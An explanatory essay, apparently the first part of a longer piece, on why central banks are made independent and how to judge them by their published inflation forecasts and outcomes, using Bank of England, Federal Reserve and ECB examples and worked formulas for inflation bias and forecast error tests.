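# Judging independent central banks by their forecasts and inflation outcomes, and what this offers for delegating authority to AI

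## What is delegated to an independent central bank, and why

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and steers its short-term interest rates. The best known are the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve in the United States and the European Central Bank (ECB), which serves the euro countries. Their main task is monetary policy, which means moving interest rates to keep inflation, the yearly rise in consumer prices, low and steady. In most rich democracies, a committee of unelected officials now sets these rates. The central bank is called independent because the committee's members serve long fixed terms and elected politicians give them no instructions about the rate.

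Governments set up most of these arrangements after the inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s. Alan Taylor, a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, writes in *Getting the right directions* that a jump in energy prices started that inflation and weak policy let it continue for years. By the early 1990s there was broad agreement that decisions that hurt in the short term but help in the long term should not be subject to day-to-day political pressure.

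Raising interest rates puts some people out of work and moves income from borrowers to savers, and voters cannot remove the officials who make that decision. But these officials leave an unusually full record. They publish numerical forecasts and explain their decisions in public, and most of them aim at a published inflation target. We can therefore use figures to judge how well they have used their power. The standard for judging them depends on what the government delegated to them and why.

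### From the interest rate to prices

Commercial banks keep accounts at the central bank and use the balances, called reserves, to pay one another. The central bank sets the interest it pays on reserves and the interest it charges when it lends to banks. A bank that can earn 4% on reserves without risk will not lend to a customer at 3%, so the central bank's rate spreads to loans and savings accounts across the economy. The central bank thus acts indirectly, by making banks' lending more expensive or cheaper. As the political theorist Jens van 't Klooster (2025) explains in *Central Banks*, commercial banks create most of the money in circulation when they grant loans, and the central bank seldom deals with households or ordinary firms.

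Suppose the committee raises its interest rate from 3% to 4%. New mortgages cost more, some firms put off investments, and savings earn more, so spending falls. Firms that sell less find it harder to raise prices. They also hire less, so pay rises shrink and firms' costs grow more slowly. The higher rate also attracts foreign money, which strengthens the currency and makes imports cheaper.

This process is slow because contracts delay nearly every step. A household with a fixed-rate mortgage sees no change in its payments until the term ends. A firm halfway through building a factory usually finishes it. Many wage agreements run for a year, and firms change their prices only occasionally. Most of the effect on inflation comes one to two years after the decision, sometimes later, and the lag varies. A committee that waited for high inflation before acting would always act too late, so it has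 to set today's rate based on a forecast.

### Who sets the goal, and who chooses the means

*How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, by Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer (1994), gave the standard distinction between two kinds of central bank independence. A central bank has goal independence when it is free to set the final aims of monetary policy, for instance to decide that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has operational independence, which the paper calls "instrument independence", when it is free to choose the means of reaching an aim. The paper's example of operational independence without goal independence is New Zealand's central bank, whose contract with the government spelled out its goals and left the method to the bank. A bank ordered to make the money stock grow at a fixed rate would have neither kind.

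The Bank of England, the Federal Reserve and the ECB all have operational independence, but they differ in how far they set their own goals. The British government writes to the Bank of England each year with its remit, currently inflation of 2% on the consumer price index. Van 't Klooster finds that it is the only major central bank that receives its numerical target from a finance ministry. In the United States, Congress has legislated for "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates", with no guidance on what to do when those aims conflict. The Federal Reserve itself defined "stable prices" as 2% inflation and chose the price index. The ECB also sets its own numerical target under a general duty to maintain price stability, and elected governments had no say in the strategy review it completed in 2021. It arguably has the most goal independence of the three,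 because no single legislature can rewrite its mandate.

These differences affect how to judge the banks' results. The government sets the Bank of England's inflation target. The Federal Reserve and the ECB partly define their own targets, so anyone judging their record has to ask whether the target was a fair reading of the mandate as well as whether they hit it.

### Why a well-meaning government ends up with inflation

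*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, 1977) gives the classic argument that elected politicians would do this job badly even if they were competent, acted in good faith and hired the same economists.

Their simplest example is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, but once houses go up, the government's best choice is to pay for dams and levees. People know this, so they build houses, and the government then builds the levees. It acts sensibly at each step but ends up with a result it wanted to avoid. A firm promise never to build levees would have prevented this, but only if people believed the promise.

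Inflation has the same structure. Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people, and output rises for a while. A government may well want this. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1981), Robert Barro and David Gordon describe a policymaker who shares the public's preferences exactly and wants the extra employment because income tax and unemployment benefit hold employment below the level that would be best for everybody.

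Write π for inflation, πᵉ for the inflation that people expected when they signed their contracts, α for the effect of surprise inflation on output, k for the output gain the government seeks, and λ for the weight it puts on output relative to inflation. The government wants to make this loss as small as possible:

π² + λ(α(π − πᵉ) − k)²

The first term is the cost of inflation. The second is the cost of falling short of the output gain. (Zero stands for the ideal rate of inflation; where the ideal is 2%, read π as the distance from 2%.) When the government acts, the contracts are already signed, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. Differentiating with respect to π and setting the result to zero gives

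π + λα(α(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0

The public can do this sum as well. People who understand the government's position will expect the inflation that it is going to choose, so πᵉ = π. The surprise disappears, the inner bracket shrinks to −k, and what remains is

π = λαk

Economists call this the inflation bias. Output is the same as it would have been with no inflation, because everyone expected the inflation. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) works through the same problem with unemployment in place of output. It notes that policymakers who care a great deal about jobs end up with higher inflation than other policymakers, but no higher employment.

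In an example with invented numbers, one point of surprise inflation raises output by 0.5% (α = 0.5), the government wants output 2% above normal (k = 2), and λ is 4. If people expect zero inflation, the government's best choice is 2%, which raises output by 1%. People who foresee this will expect 2%, and the best choice is then 3%. If they expect 3%, it is 3.5%. Expected and actual inflation converge on 4%, which is λαk. When people expect 4%, the government no longer wants to go higher, because further inflation would do more harm than the extra output is worth.

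Keeping inflation at zero when people expect zero gives a loss of 16, and surprising them with 2% lowers the loss to 8. But once people's expectations adjust, inflation settles at 4% with no gain in output, and the loss is 32. Barro and Gordon found the same order in a companion paper, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983). Cheating gives a better result than keeping the rule, and keeping the rule gives a better result than discretion, but a policymaker can't keep cheating people who have learned to expect it. They also noted that public debt gives governments a second reason to create surprise inflation. The United States owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so each percentage point of surprise inflation cut the real value of its debt by about $10 billion.

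In the 1983 model, a government's concern for its reputation can keep inflation below the discretionary rate, but not at zero. People who catch the government cheating expect high inflation for one period, then trust it again. The threat of that punishment is too weak to sustain zero inflation because the gain from cheating comes today and the equally large penalty comes later. This result depends on the form of the model. With the quadratic loss and the numbers above, cheating gains 8 and the following year's punishment costs 16, so a government that gave next year more than half the weight of this one would keep its promise. Governments facing an election may not be so patient. Debelle, in a later speech, *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, names the temptation to overstimulate the economy before a vote as one of the primary motives for independence.

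### From a rule to a banker

Kydland and Prescott argued for a rule, which does not strictly require an independent central bank. A rule for the money supply needs only, as Debelle and Fischer put it, "a technical institute to implement the rule". But a rule simple enough to write down cannot cope with events that its designers did not foresee. A fixed rate of money growth, for example, makes no allowance for an oil embargo. Some discretion has to remain, and the difficulty is to find someone who can exercise it without giving in to the temptation to inflate.

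Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) proposed a conservative central banker, one who cares more about inflation than society does. In the formula this means a smaller λ, and the bias shrinks in proportion. The drawback appears when a supply shock raises prices and lowers output together. If the shock arrives after wages are set and before the banker acts, a banker with society's preferences would let inflation rise for a time to cushion output, while a conservative banker would cushion output less.

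The table continues the invented example. The last column gives the average loss, calculated with society's own weights and assuming supply shocks have a typical size (standard deviation) of 2% of output.

| Banker's weight on output (λ) | Average inflation | Change in output after a −2% shock | Extra inflation after that shock | Average loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, the same as society's | 4% | −1% | 2 points | 40 |
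| 1, a conservative banker | 1% | −1.6% | 0.8 points | 27.9 |
| 0, inflation alone | 0% | −2% | none | 32 |

In Rogoff's model, the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, and one who ignores output makes society worse off than a moderate would. Lars Svensson argued in *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that a well-chosen inflation target can do better still. If a banker with society's preferences is given a target below the best inflation rate by exactly the amount of the inflation bias, the lower target offsets the bias and the banker still cushions shocks fully. The result holds in this simple form only if shocks to output do not persist from one year to the next.

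Debelle and Fischer thought there was a real danger that a central bank would put too much weight on low inflation. They estimated that in the early 1980s Germany lost output worth about 3.6% of GDP for each percentage point by which inflation fell, compared with about 1.8% in the United States. Germany's Bundesbank was the model of an independent central bank, and its credibility should have kept that loss small. Two recessions are thin evidence, and the countries faced different shocks, but the comparison supports the division of labour that Debelle and Fischer recommended. They wanted politicians to decide how much unemployment to accept for steadier prices, because that is a choice about whose interests count, and then to leave interest rates to the central bank.

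One way to get a banker who resists the temptation is to appoint someone with the right tastes, if governments can recognise such people. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020) that officials who value the esteem of the public and of their profession above short-term popularity will stick to a mandate, provided that others can see whether they have done so. He also argues that keeping control of money away from ministers protects the legislature, because a government that controls the printing of money can inflate away its debts, which amounts to a tax that no parliament has approved. This case for insulation does not depend on an inflation-bias model.

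Tucker's two arguments and the theory of the bias are reasons to expect independence to help, but they don't show that it has. *Central bank independence* (2005), a survey for the New Palgrave dictionary of economics, acknowledges that economists still dispute how to interpret the cross-country correlations that encouraged the reforms.

### What there is to score

If the desire for esteem keeps central bankers committed to their goal, outsiders must be able to check whether they met it. Tucker observes that committing to something vague is "hardly commitment at all". An inflation target is specific enough to check. Because decisions take time to affect inflation, outsiders can also check the forecasts on which the committee acted.

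A *forecast* is a statement about a figure not yet known. For example, a central bank might project in May 2030 that inflation will be 2.1% in May 2032. The *horizon* is the time between the forecast and the date it covers, here two years. The *outturn* is the figure statisticians later record, perhaps 3.4%. The *forecast error* is the outturn minus the forecast, here +1.3 percentage points, and a positive error means the forecast was too low. A *conditioning assumption* is a path the forecaster takes as given, such as that gas prices will follow futures prices. If gas prices then double, part of the 1.3-point error comes from that assumption, and the bank's understanding of wages and spending may have been sound.

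An evaluator can score these forecasts and compare inflation with the target. An evaluator can also assess the institution's conduct: whether officials kept to their mandate, gave reasons that others could test, changed course when the evidence changed, and admitted their mistakes. A Bank of England article, *Central bank independence and accountability*, describes openness about actions and analysis as exposing the bank's reputation to a "reckoning". Some governments add formal measures, such as open letters after a missed target or rules for dismissal.

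Doing well on one of these is weak evidence of doing well on the others. A bank's staff might forecast 4% inflation if the interest rate stays where it is. If the committee then raises the rate and inflation comes in at 2%, the forecast will appear to have a large error, even though the warning made the good outcome possible. A bank may also predict 6% inflation correctly and do nothing about it, in which case only its forecasters deserve praise. Luck can also hide a bad forecast, as when a fall in oil prices offsets a boom that nobody at the bank had noticed.

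Inflation outcomes are also an unreliable guide to a central bank's conduct. The best banker in the table deliberately lets inflation rise by 0.8 points after a supply shock, because preventing the rise would reduce output too much. A judge who looked only at the target would count this as a failure and prefer the zealot, who always hits the target but leaves society worse off. A committee could also hit its target for years by means its mandate does not allow, and no one could tell from the inflation figures.

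## Choosing the forecasts to score

A central bank produces several forecasts of the same inflation rate. Its economists write one for the committee that sets interest rates, whose members may each hold a different view, and the published forecast may assume a path for interest rates that few people inside the bank expect. Anyone who scores the bank has to choose one of these forecasts and a recorded figure to compare it with, and those choices can determine whether the bank looks skilled or careless.

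### Whose forecast

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) produces two kinds of forecast. Before each meeting of its rate-setting committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, economists at the Federal Reserve Board write a staff forecast called the Tealbook, known before 2010 as the Greenbook. The Fed releases it about five years later. Four times a year, up to nineteen committee members also submit their own projections, which the Fed publishes immediately, without names. News reports usually quote the median (middle) projection for each variable. But the member with the median projection for inflation may not be the one with the median projection for interest rates, so the medians together may not match any member's forecast.

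The Bank of England (the Bank) publishes one main forecast each quarter, together with its interest-rate decision. The Bank's economists prepare the forecast under the guidance of the nine-member Monetary Policy Committee. The ECB also publishes quarterly projections, but in the name of its staff, who prepare two of the four each year with economists from the national central banks. The ECB's Governing Council, which sets rates, uses these projections without adopting them as its own.

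| Forecast | In whose name | When the public sees it | Interest-rate path it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed Tealbook | Board staff | After about five years | One that the staff choose |
| Fed members' projections | Each member, unnamed | At once, four times a year | The policy each member thinks appropriate |
| Bank of England projection | Staff proposal that a committee majority finds reasonable | At once, quarterly | The path implied by financial markets |
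| ECB projections | Staff | At once, quarterly | The path implied by financial markets |

The Tealbook is the best evidence of what the experts really thought, because the staff who write it know that markets will not read it for years. That delay also makes it poor evidence for holding today's committee to account. A Tealbook written in late 2026 will become public around the end of 2031, when many of the members who used it will have left. A committee forecast is published in time, but it may be partly intended to influence the people who read it. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo 2025) cites an argument by Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent that policymakers' forecasts carry more strategic content than those of staff, who concentrate on predicting. If a committee publishes a low inflation forecast partly to keep wage demands down, a large error does not prove that its economists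 misread the economy.

### What the committee says its forecast is

For many years the Bank described its forecast as the committee's "best collective judgement". In May 2025 its governor, Andrew Bailey, announced that it was dropping the phrase. He explained in *Monetary policy in uncertain times* (Bailey, 2025) that a single projection had never suited a committee of nine members who each answer for their own vote. They had managed by leaving the meaning of the phrase "undefined and ambiguous" and negotiating over it. The Bank now publishes a baseline that the staff propose and a majority of the committee considers reasonable.

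This changes who is responsible for an error. Under the old description, all nine members endorsed the forecast and shared the blame if it was wrong. Now up to four of them may reject it, and the others have only called it reasonable, which is weaker than calling it the most likely outcome. If inflation comes in a point too high, we can blame the staff for the forecast and the majority for accepting it, but some of that majority may have expected a different number.

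The Bank has tried to fill the gap with individual statements. Since November 2025 the minutes have had space for each member to explain their own view, a change that *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) set out in advance. An evaluator can check these paragraphs against later events and the member's votes, though an argument is harder to score than a number. The evaluator also can't treat the baseline as a pure staff forecast. In *Central reservations*, a speech of June 2026, Taylor said that a clean separation between staff and policymakers was "still some way off". The new description of the baseline is more honest about disagreement, but it leaves unclear who is responsible for errors. It also complicates any long record. Staff scored ten years of forecasts, up to August 2025, in the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation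 Report* (2026), and nearly all of them date from the years of collective judgement.

The Bank's published figure is also a mode, the single most likely outcome, rather than the average of all possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that inflation will be 2% and a 30% chance that a gas shortage will push it to 5%. The mode is 2% and the average is 2.9%. If the forecaster has the odds exactly right and publishes the mode every time, inflation will exceed the forecast by an average of 0.9 points, and the forecaster would fail a test for bias despite judging the risks correctly.

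In February 2026 the committee added another condition. The central projection in that month's *Monetary Policy Report* (Bank of England, 2026) describes how the majority expected the economy to evolve if neither of two risks, persistent inflation and weak demand, materialised to a meaningful degree. A defender of the Bank can then explain away almost any miss by pointing to the risk that came true. An evaluator should therefore decide which conditions will excuse an error before the outcome is known.

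### Which interest-rate path

Future inflation depends on future interest rates, which the central bank will set, so every central bank forecast needs an assumption about what the bank will do. The simplest assumption is that the rate stays where it is, which the Bank of England once used. But a constant rate is least believable when inflation is far from target, which is when accurate forecasts matter most.

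The Bank and the ECB now base their forecasts on the interest rate path that financial markets imply. This spares the committee from announcing its own intentions, but the markets have often been wrong. Coroneo compared the Bank's actual rate with the market paths it has used since 2004. In 2010 and 2011 traders expected increases that did not come, and in the years before her 2025 paper they kept expecting lower rates than the Bank went on to set. An error in the assumed rate can also hide part of an error in the forecast. After 2021 the Bank raised rates further than its forecasts had assumed, which should have pulled inflation below those forecasts. Inflation still came in far above them, so the raw forecast errors understate how wrong the forecasters were.

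Market paths also contain a risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for uncertainty, which can push the path above what traders expect. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* shows how this affects a forecast. The Bank's rate was 3.75%, and the market path had it rising to 4.2% by the autumn of 2027 and staying there. On that path, the Bank projected inflation of 1.8% in the autumn of 2028. In a staff simulation with lower rates, inflation returned to 2% early in 2028 and stayed close to it. If the committee follows something like the lower path and inflation settles at 2%, a simple score will record an error of +0.2 percentage points, even though the forecasters made no mistake.

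Taylor thinks the market path has done more damage than this. He says the Bank assumed interest rates high enough to hold inflation below 2%, yet its forecasts showed inflation ending near 2%. That was consistent only if households and firms were about to spend more than usual, and they did not. He reports that the errors from February 2025 to February 2026 were all in the same direction, with inflation lower and the economy weaker than the Bank had forecast. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is a single year of overlapping forecasts, and Taylor favours lower rates than most of his colleagues. He says the errors may also have arisen because households kept saving in an uncertain time.

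The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand publish their expected interest rate paths, which makes their forecasts easier to score because each bank has stated both what it expects to do and what it expects to happen. Coroneo considers the likely policy path the best basis for an accurate forecast, and suggests leaving the work to staff if policymakers don't want to reveal their views. The objection to publishing a path is that the public may treat it as a promise.

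Each member at the Fed forecasts on the assumption that policy will be what he or she thinks appropriate, and since 2012 the Fed has published the interest rates members assume as a chart of dots. A member who expects inflation to stay high can write down a higher interest rate and project that inflation will return to target. If the other members then vote for a lower rate, the forecast's assumption no longer holds, and we can learn little from the resulting error about how well that member understands the economy.

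Besides interest rates, the Bank's conditioning assumptions include energy prices and exchange rates taken from the markets, and taxes and public spending taken from announced government plans. These assumptions can contradict one another. If traders expect the government to spend more than it has announced, they will also expect higher interest rates. The Bank's forecast then includes the higher rates without the spending, so its growth forecast is too low. During the pandemic, the Bank assumed that the government's furlough scheme would end on the announced date. Ministers kept postponing that date, which explains part of the error in the unemployment forecasts.

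### Which horizon, and which outturn

The Bank of England forecasts the first two quarters with statistical models that extend recent data, including detailed price figures. For the rest of the three years, its staff use a model of how households and firms behave, then adjust the results by judgement. A good score at three months therefore shows that the Bank reads current data well. Because interest rates act slowly, scores at longer horizons are better evidence of whether the committee had sound advice.

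The official figure for the outturn may change. Suppose the Bank forecasts growth of 1.5%, and the statistics office first reports 1.4% but revises this to 2.2% three years later, when it has fuller information from tax records and company accounts. The forecast error is −0.1 points against the first release and +0.7 against the revised figure. The first release is the fairer test of whether the forecaster could predict the numbers policymakers would see, while the revised figure is a better test of whether the forecaster understood the economy.

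The Bank of England's staff compared forecasts with figures published three years after the event, or with the latest available where those did not exist. They found that the forecasts for growth and the labour market looked worse against these figures than against first releases. The choice does not matter for British consumer price inflation, because the statistics office does not revise the index. Statisticians do revise the price index behind the Fed's 2% goal, so the Fed's inflation outcomes are less certain.

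### How to read a fan chart

A single figure for inflation in two years' time will almost certainly be wrong, so it is more useful to know how far off it might be. The Bank shows this with a fan chart, which displays a range of outcomes as coloured bands that widen with the horizon. Inflation should fall in the darkest, central band 30 times out of 100. It should fall in the next pair of bands, one above and one below, another 30 times, and in the outermost pair another 30. That leaves a 10% chance that inflation will fall outside the fan.

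One outturn outside the fan therefore proves little, so an evaluator has to count outturns across many forecasts. For 40 quarterly forecasts, about 12 outturns should fall in the darkest band and about four outside the fan. If 15 fall outside, the Bank was overconfident. Even 40 forecasts amount to fewer than 40 independent tests, because a sudden jump in gas prices throws off every forecast already made for that period. Ten years of quarterly forecasts made two years ahead cover only about five non-overlapping periods.

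The meaning of the fan has also changed. The committee used to widen one side when it saw more risk in that direction. The July 2026 fans are based only on the size of past errors from 2004 to mid-2025, excluding the pandemic. The committee now describes the balance of risks in words. In July it judged that inflation was more likely to exceed the central projection than to fall short of it, but the width of the fan did not reflect this. Counting how many outturns fall inside the fan will now show whether the future resembles the past two decades, but we can learn little from it about how well the committee judges risk.

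Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, recommended in a 2024 review that the Bank drop fan charts and publish alternative scenarios. Coroneo answers that the two serve different purposes, because a scenario explores one risk while a fan chart gives probabilities for the whole range of outcomes. Taylor also defends fan charts, and blames their poor reputation on badly chosen central forecasts and adjustments. Coroneo and Taylor have the better case when the aim is scoring, because an evaluator cannot test whether a bank is overconfident unless the bank publishes probabilities.

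### Scenarios and the missing forecast of April 2026

Dhami and colleagues define a scenario as "a plausible story for how developments could unfold". For example, a bank might say that if oil rises to $130 a barrel and workers win large pay rises in response, inflation will reach 6%. If roughly those conditions occur, we can check whether inflation came close to 6%. If oil stays at $80, the scenario was neither right nor wrong. Checking whether inflation landed between the highest and lowest scenarios also tells us little, because a bank can always spread them further apart. When the Bank of England introduced its two scenarios in May 2025, Bailey warned against inferring any probabilities from the choice of scenarios.

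By April 2026 war in the Middle East had disrupted energy supplies, and the Bank of England's February projection, in which inflation fell to about 2% from April, was out of date. The April issue of the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) offered few forecasts besides three scenarios, and it made none of them central. According to Taylor, the Bank had gone without a central forecast only once before in recent memory, in May 2020, when it published a single illustrative scenario. In July 2026 the Bank again published a central projection, which lay between a milder scenario and an adverse one.

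The scenarios differ in energy prices and in second-round effects, which occur when workers seek higher pay and firms raise other prices in response to the first increase. All six paths assume the market path for interest rates.

| Path | Energy prices | Second-round effects | Peak inflation | Inflation after about three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, A | As in futures markets | None | 3.6% | 1.7% |
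| April, B | Same peak, slower fall | Modest | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| April, C | Sharp and lasting rise, oil to $130 | Strong | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| July, milder | Slightly below the central path | None | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| July, central | As in futures markets | Moderate | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| July, adverse | Oil about 30% and gas about 60% above the central path | Strong | 4.5% | 2.4% |

Energy prices and second-round effects rise together from A to C, so no published scenario covered a case in which energy followed the path in A while pay rose as in B. Taylor later showed results for all nine combinations of the two. His Scenario T, which combined futures prices with the Bank's usual judgement about second-round effects, lay between A and B. It is the closest to the forecast the Bank would normally have published, but it cannot count as the committee's forecast because one member presented it, nearly two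 months later.

The April report did contain one forecast we can score, a staff projection of inflation for the next six months. Inflation in June was 2.6%, 0.4 percentage points lower than the staff had expected. The Bank of England attributed this to weaker price rises across a wide range of goods and services, above all food. This result is useful, but it covers only two or three months, so it doesn't test forecasts over the longer period in which interest rates affect inflation.

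The lack of a central forecast in April may also make the Bank's record look better than it is. If a bank withdraws its central forecast whenever the future is most uncertain, its worst errors never enter the average. Taylor argues that a central forecast exists anyway, since staff cannot build a scenario without knowing what it departs from. The Bank could keep that forecast on file and release it later, as the Fed does with the Tealbook.

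### The argument over publishing

At the end of October, Koroes (2026) reported in *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* that Robert Hetzel, formerly of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, wanted the Fed to publish the Tealbook and its meeting transcripts sooner, for the sake of accountability. A staff forecast published after five years helps historians but does little to help a legislature question the officials who used it.

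Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, argues for ending forward guidance, the practice of signalling where interest rates are likely to go. Before his appointment, he warned that officials who publish forecasts find it hard to go back on them. Coroneo cites a study that lends this some support, finding that previously announced rate paths may influence later decisions. But she also cites research finding that the Fed's published rate projections, known as the dots, reduced uncertainty in financial markets. The Fed was still publishing the dots in June 2026, when Taylor presented them as an alternative to the market path.

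It is hard to publish an inflation forecast without giving some guidance about interest rates. Taylor describes how, when the Bank of England's forecast showed inflation ending below 2% under the interest rates markets expected, people concluded that the committee thought those rates too high. If the Fed wanted to stop guiding markets altogether, it might therefore have to withdraw its members' inflation projections as well as their interest rate projections (the "dots"). Outsiders would then have no official forecast to score until the staff forecasts in the Tealbook were released.

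However, Hetzel's and Warsh's proposals are compatible. The Fed could stop signalling its next moves and still release each Tealbook after one or two years, when traders could no longer learn much from it about coming decisions. But economists might write more cautiously if they expect an earlier release, and the Tealbook is valuable to evaluators mainly because its authors have had little reason to be cautious.

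## Testing forecasts for accuracy, bias and use of information

A forecaster can make large errors, tend to err in one direction, or overlook information that was already available. Economists test for these faults separately because a forecaster may have one without another. In January 2026 the Bank of England's staff ran the standard tests on the forecasts the Bank published from February 2015 to August 2025. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas and many of the inflation forecasts, so a reader can work the tests by hand.

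The table shows eight of those forecasts, each for inflation one year ahead. For comparison, the last column gives the error from assuming that inflation would stay at its latest published rate, which economists call a random walk forecast.

| Forecast made | Quarter forecast | Bank's forecast (%) | Outturn (%) | Bank's error | Random walk's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Q1 2023 | 5.21 | 10.26 | +5.05 | +5.35 |
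| May 2022 | Q2 2023 | 6.65 | 8.34 | +1.69 | +2.12 |
| August 2022 | Q3 2023 | 9.52 | 6.70 | −2.82 | −2.46 |
| November 2022 | Q4 2023 | 5.20 | 4.21 | −0.99 | −5.81 |
| February 2023 | Q1 2024 | 3.01 | 3.59 | +0.58 | −7.15 |
| May 2023 | Q2 2024 | 3.38 | 2.04 | −1.34 | −8.15 |
| August 2023 | Q3 2024 | 2.78 | 2.03 | −0.75 | −6.37 |
| November 2023 | Q4 2024 | 3.13 | 2.48 | −0.65 | −4.24 |

### The size of a typical miss

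The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE). For N forecast errors, ε₁ to ε_N, it is

RMSE = √[(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_N²) / N]

The squares of the Bank's eight errors add up to 40.4, an average of about 5, so the root mean square error (RMSE) is 2.2 percentage points. The average error, ignoring signs, is lower, at 1.7 points, because squaring gives large misses extra weight. The forecast of February 2022 alone accounts for 63% of the sum of squares. In November 2021 the Bank forecast inflation of 3.4% for the end of 2022, but actual inflation was 10.8%. Adding that forecast to the eight raises the RMSE to 3.2 points.

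Squaring the errors makes sense if a four-point miss does four times the harm of a two-point miss. The loss function in the inflation-bias model makes the same assumption about inflation itself. If the larger miss is only twice as bad, it makes more sense to average the absolute errors.

The next table gives the Bank's published results for inflation. Bias is the average error, so a positive figure means inflation was higher than forecast on average.

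| | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, 2015–19 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| RMSE, 2022–25 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Bias, 2015–19 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Bias, 2022–25 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The typical error in the Bank's one-year inflation forecasts grew sixfold, while its forecasts for the current quarter, which could draw on the latest price data, stayed accurate. Wage forecasts also got much worse, with the one-year RMSE rising from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Staff wrote that errors had increased "across the board", but in their own figures the RMSE for unemployment three years ahead fell from 1.1 points to 0.5.

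### Comparison with simpler methods

A large error may reflect a bad forecaster or a year that nobody could have predicted. To tell which, staff compared the Bank's forecasts with benchmark forecasts for the same periods, made using only the data available at the time.

The simplest benchmark in their report is an autoregression, an equation that predicts a variable from its own last one or two values. Suppose the equation predicts next quarter's inflation as 0.4 plus 0.8 times this quarter's. If inflation is now 10%, the equation predicts 8.4% next quarter, then 7.1%, then 6.1%, drifting towards 2%. It uses no information about gas prices, wages or interest rates.

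A vector autoregression lets each variable depend on past values of all the others. The Bank's version has 20 variables, so even one lag of each requires 400 coefficients, far too many to estimate reliably from quarterly data that begin in 1997. The Bayesian method starts by assuming that most of these coefficients are near simple default values, and moves its estimates away from those defaults only as far as the data justify.

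COMPASS is the Bank's main model of how households and firms behave. For this comparison, staff ran it without the judgement-based adjustments they usually make. The last benchmark is the average forecast from a survey of outside organisations.

Staff then divided each benchmark's RMSE by the Bank's. A ratio above 1 means that the Bank was more accurate.

| Benchmark | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
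|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inflation** | | | | |
| Autoregression | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| COMPASS without judgement | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Outside forecasters | not available | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Unemployment** | | | | |
| Autoregression | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Outside forecasters | not available | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The Bank's large lead in the current quarter comes at least partly from monthly price figures that the models, built on quarterly data, do not use. Staff gave the vector autoregression and COMPASS the Bank's own near-term forecasts and conditioning assumptions, which narrows the Bank's lead at one year. Abiry and colleagues show that without this information, the vector autoregression's ratio at one year is 1.7.

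Beyond the first year, the Bank forecast inflation no better than an autoregression, an equation that uses only past inflation. In 2022–25 the autoregression's bias was 3.9 percentage points at two years and 4.0 at three, almost the same as the Bank's. This is probably because both forecast that inflation would return to about 2%, so both missed by the gap between 2% and actual inflation. At one year the Bank did better, with a bias of 1.9 points against the autoregression's 3.3.

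These ratios support the staff's view that exceptional events, rather than a weakness peculiar to the Bank, caused much of the deterioration. But a ratio of 1 also means that a large staff with many models did not measurably improve on an autoregression at two years, the horizon at which interest rates have much of their effect on inflation. The forecasts are still useful because the committee also uses them to work out how a change in gas prices or taxes might spread through the economy, which an autoregression can't show.

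COMPASS appears to forecast slightly better than the Bank two and three years ahead, but this does not establish that the committee's judgement made the forecasts worse. Although staff re-estimated the model for each quarter on data from the time, they used the version that the Bank adopted in February 2025, with an improved treatment of energy. The designers of that version had already seen the energy shock on which staff tested it.

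The Bank's unemployment forecasts are harder to defend. For the current quarter, their typical error was about three times that of the autoregression. The shifting end date of the furlough scheme explains part of this, but staff acknowledge that errors were relatively large in other periods too.

### Could the difference be luck?

A forecaster can beat a rival over a few years by chance. The standard check is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each period, take the rival's squared error and subtract the Bank's. Call the result d. If the two forecasters are equally good, d should average zero in the long run. The test statistic is

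DM = d̄ / √(V/N)

where d̄ is the average of d over N periods and V measures how much d varies, including the tendency of neighbouring values to move together. If the forecasters are equally good and N is large, the statistic falls outside the range from −1.96 to +1.96 only 5% of the time.

In the table of eight forecasts, the random walk has an RMSE of 5.6 against the Bank's 2.2, and d averages 26. If the eight values of d were independent, the statistic would be about 3.2. But one-year forecasts made three months apart cover nine of the same months, so the same surprise affects both. Allowing for that overlap lowers the statistic to 2.8, and a small-sample correction that Abiry and colleagues also apply lowers it to 1.5. The threshold with eight observations is about 2.4. These two years of forecasts therefore don't establish that the Bank is the better forecaster, even though its typical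 miss was less than half as large as the random walk's.

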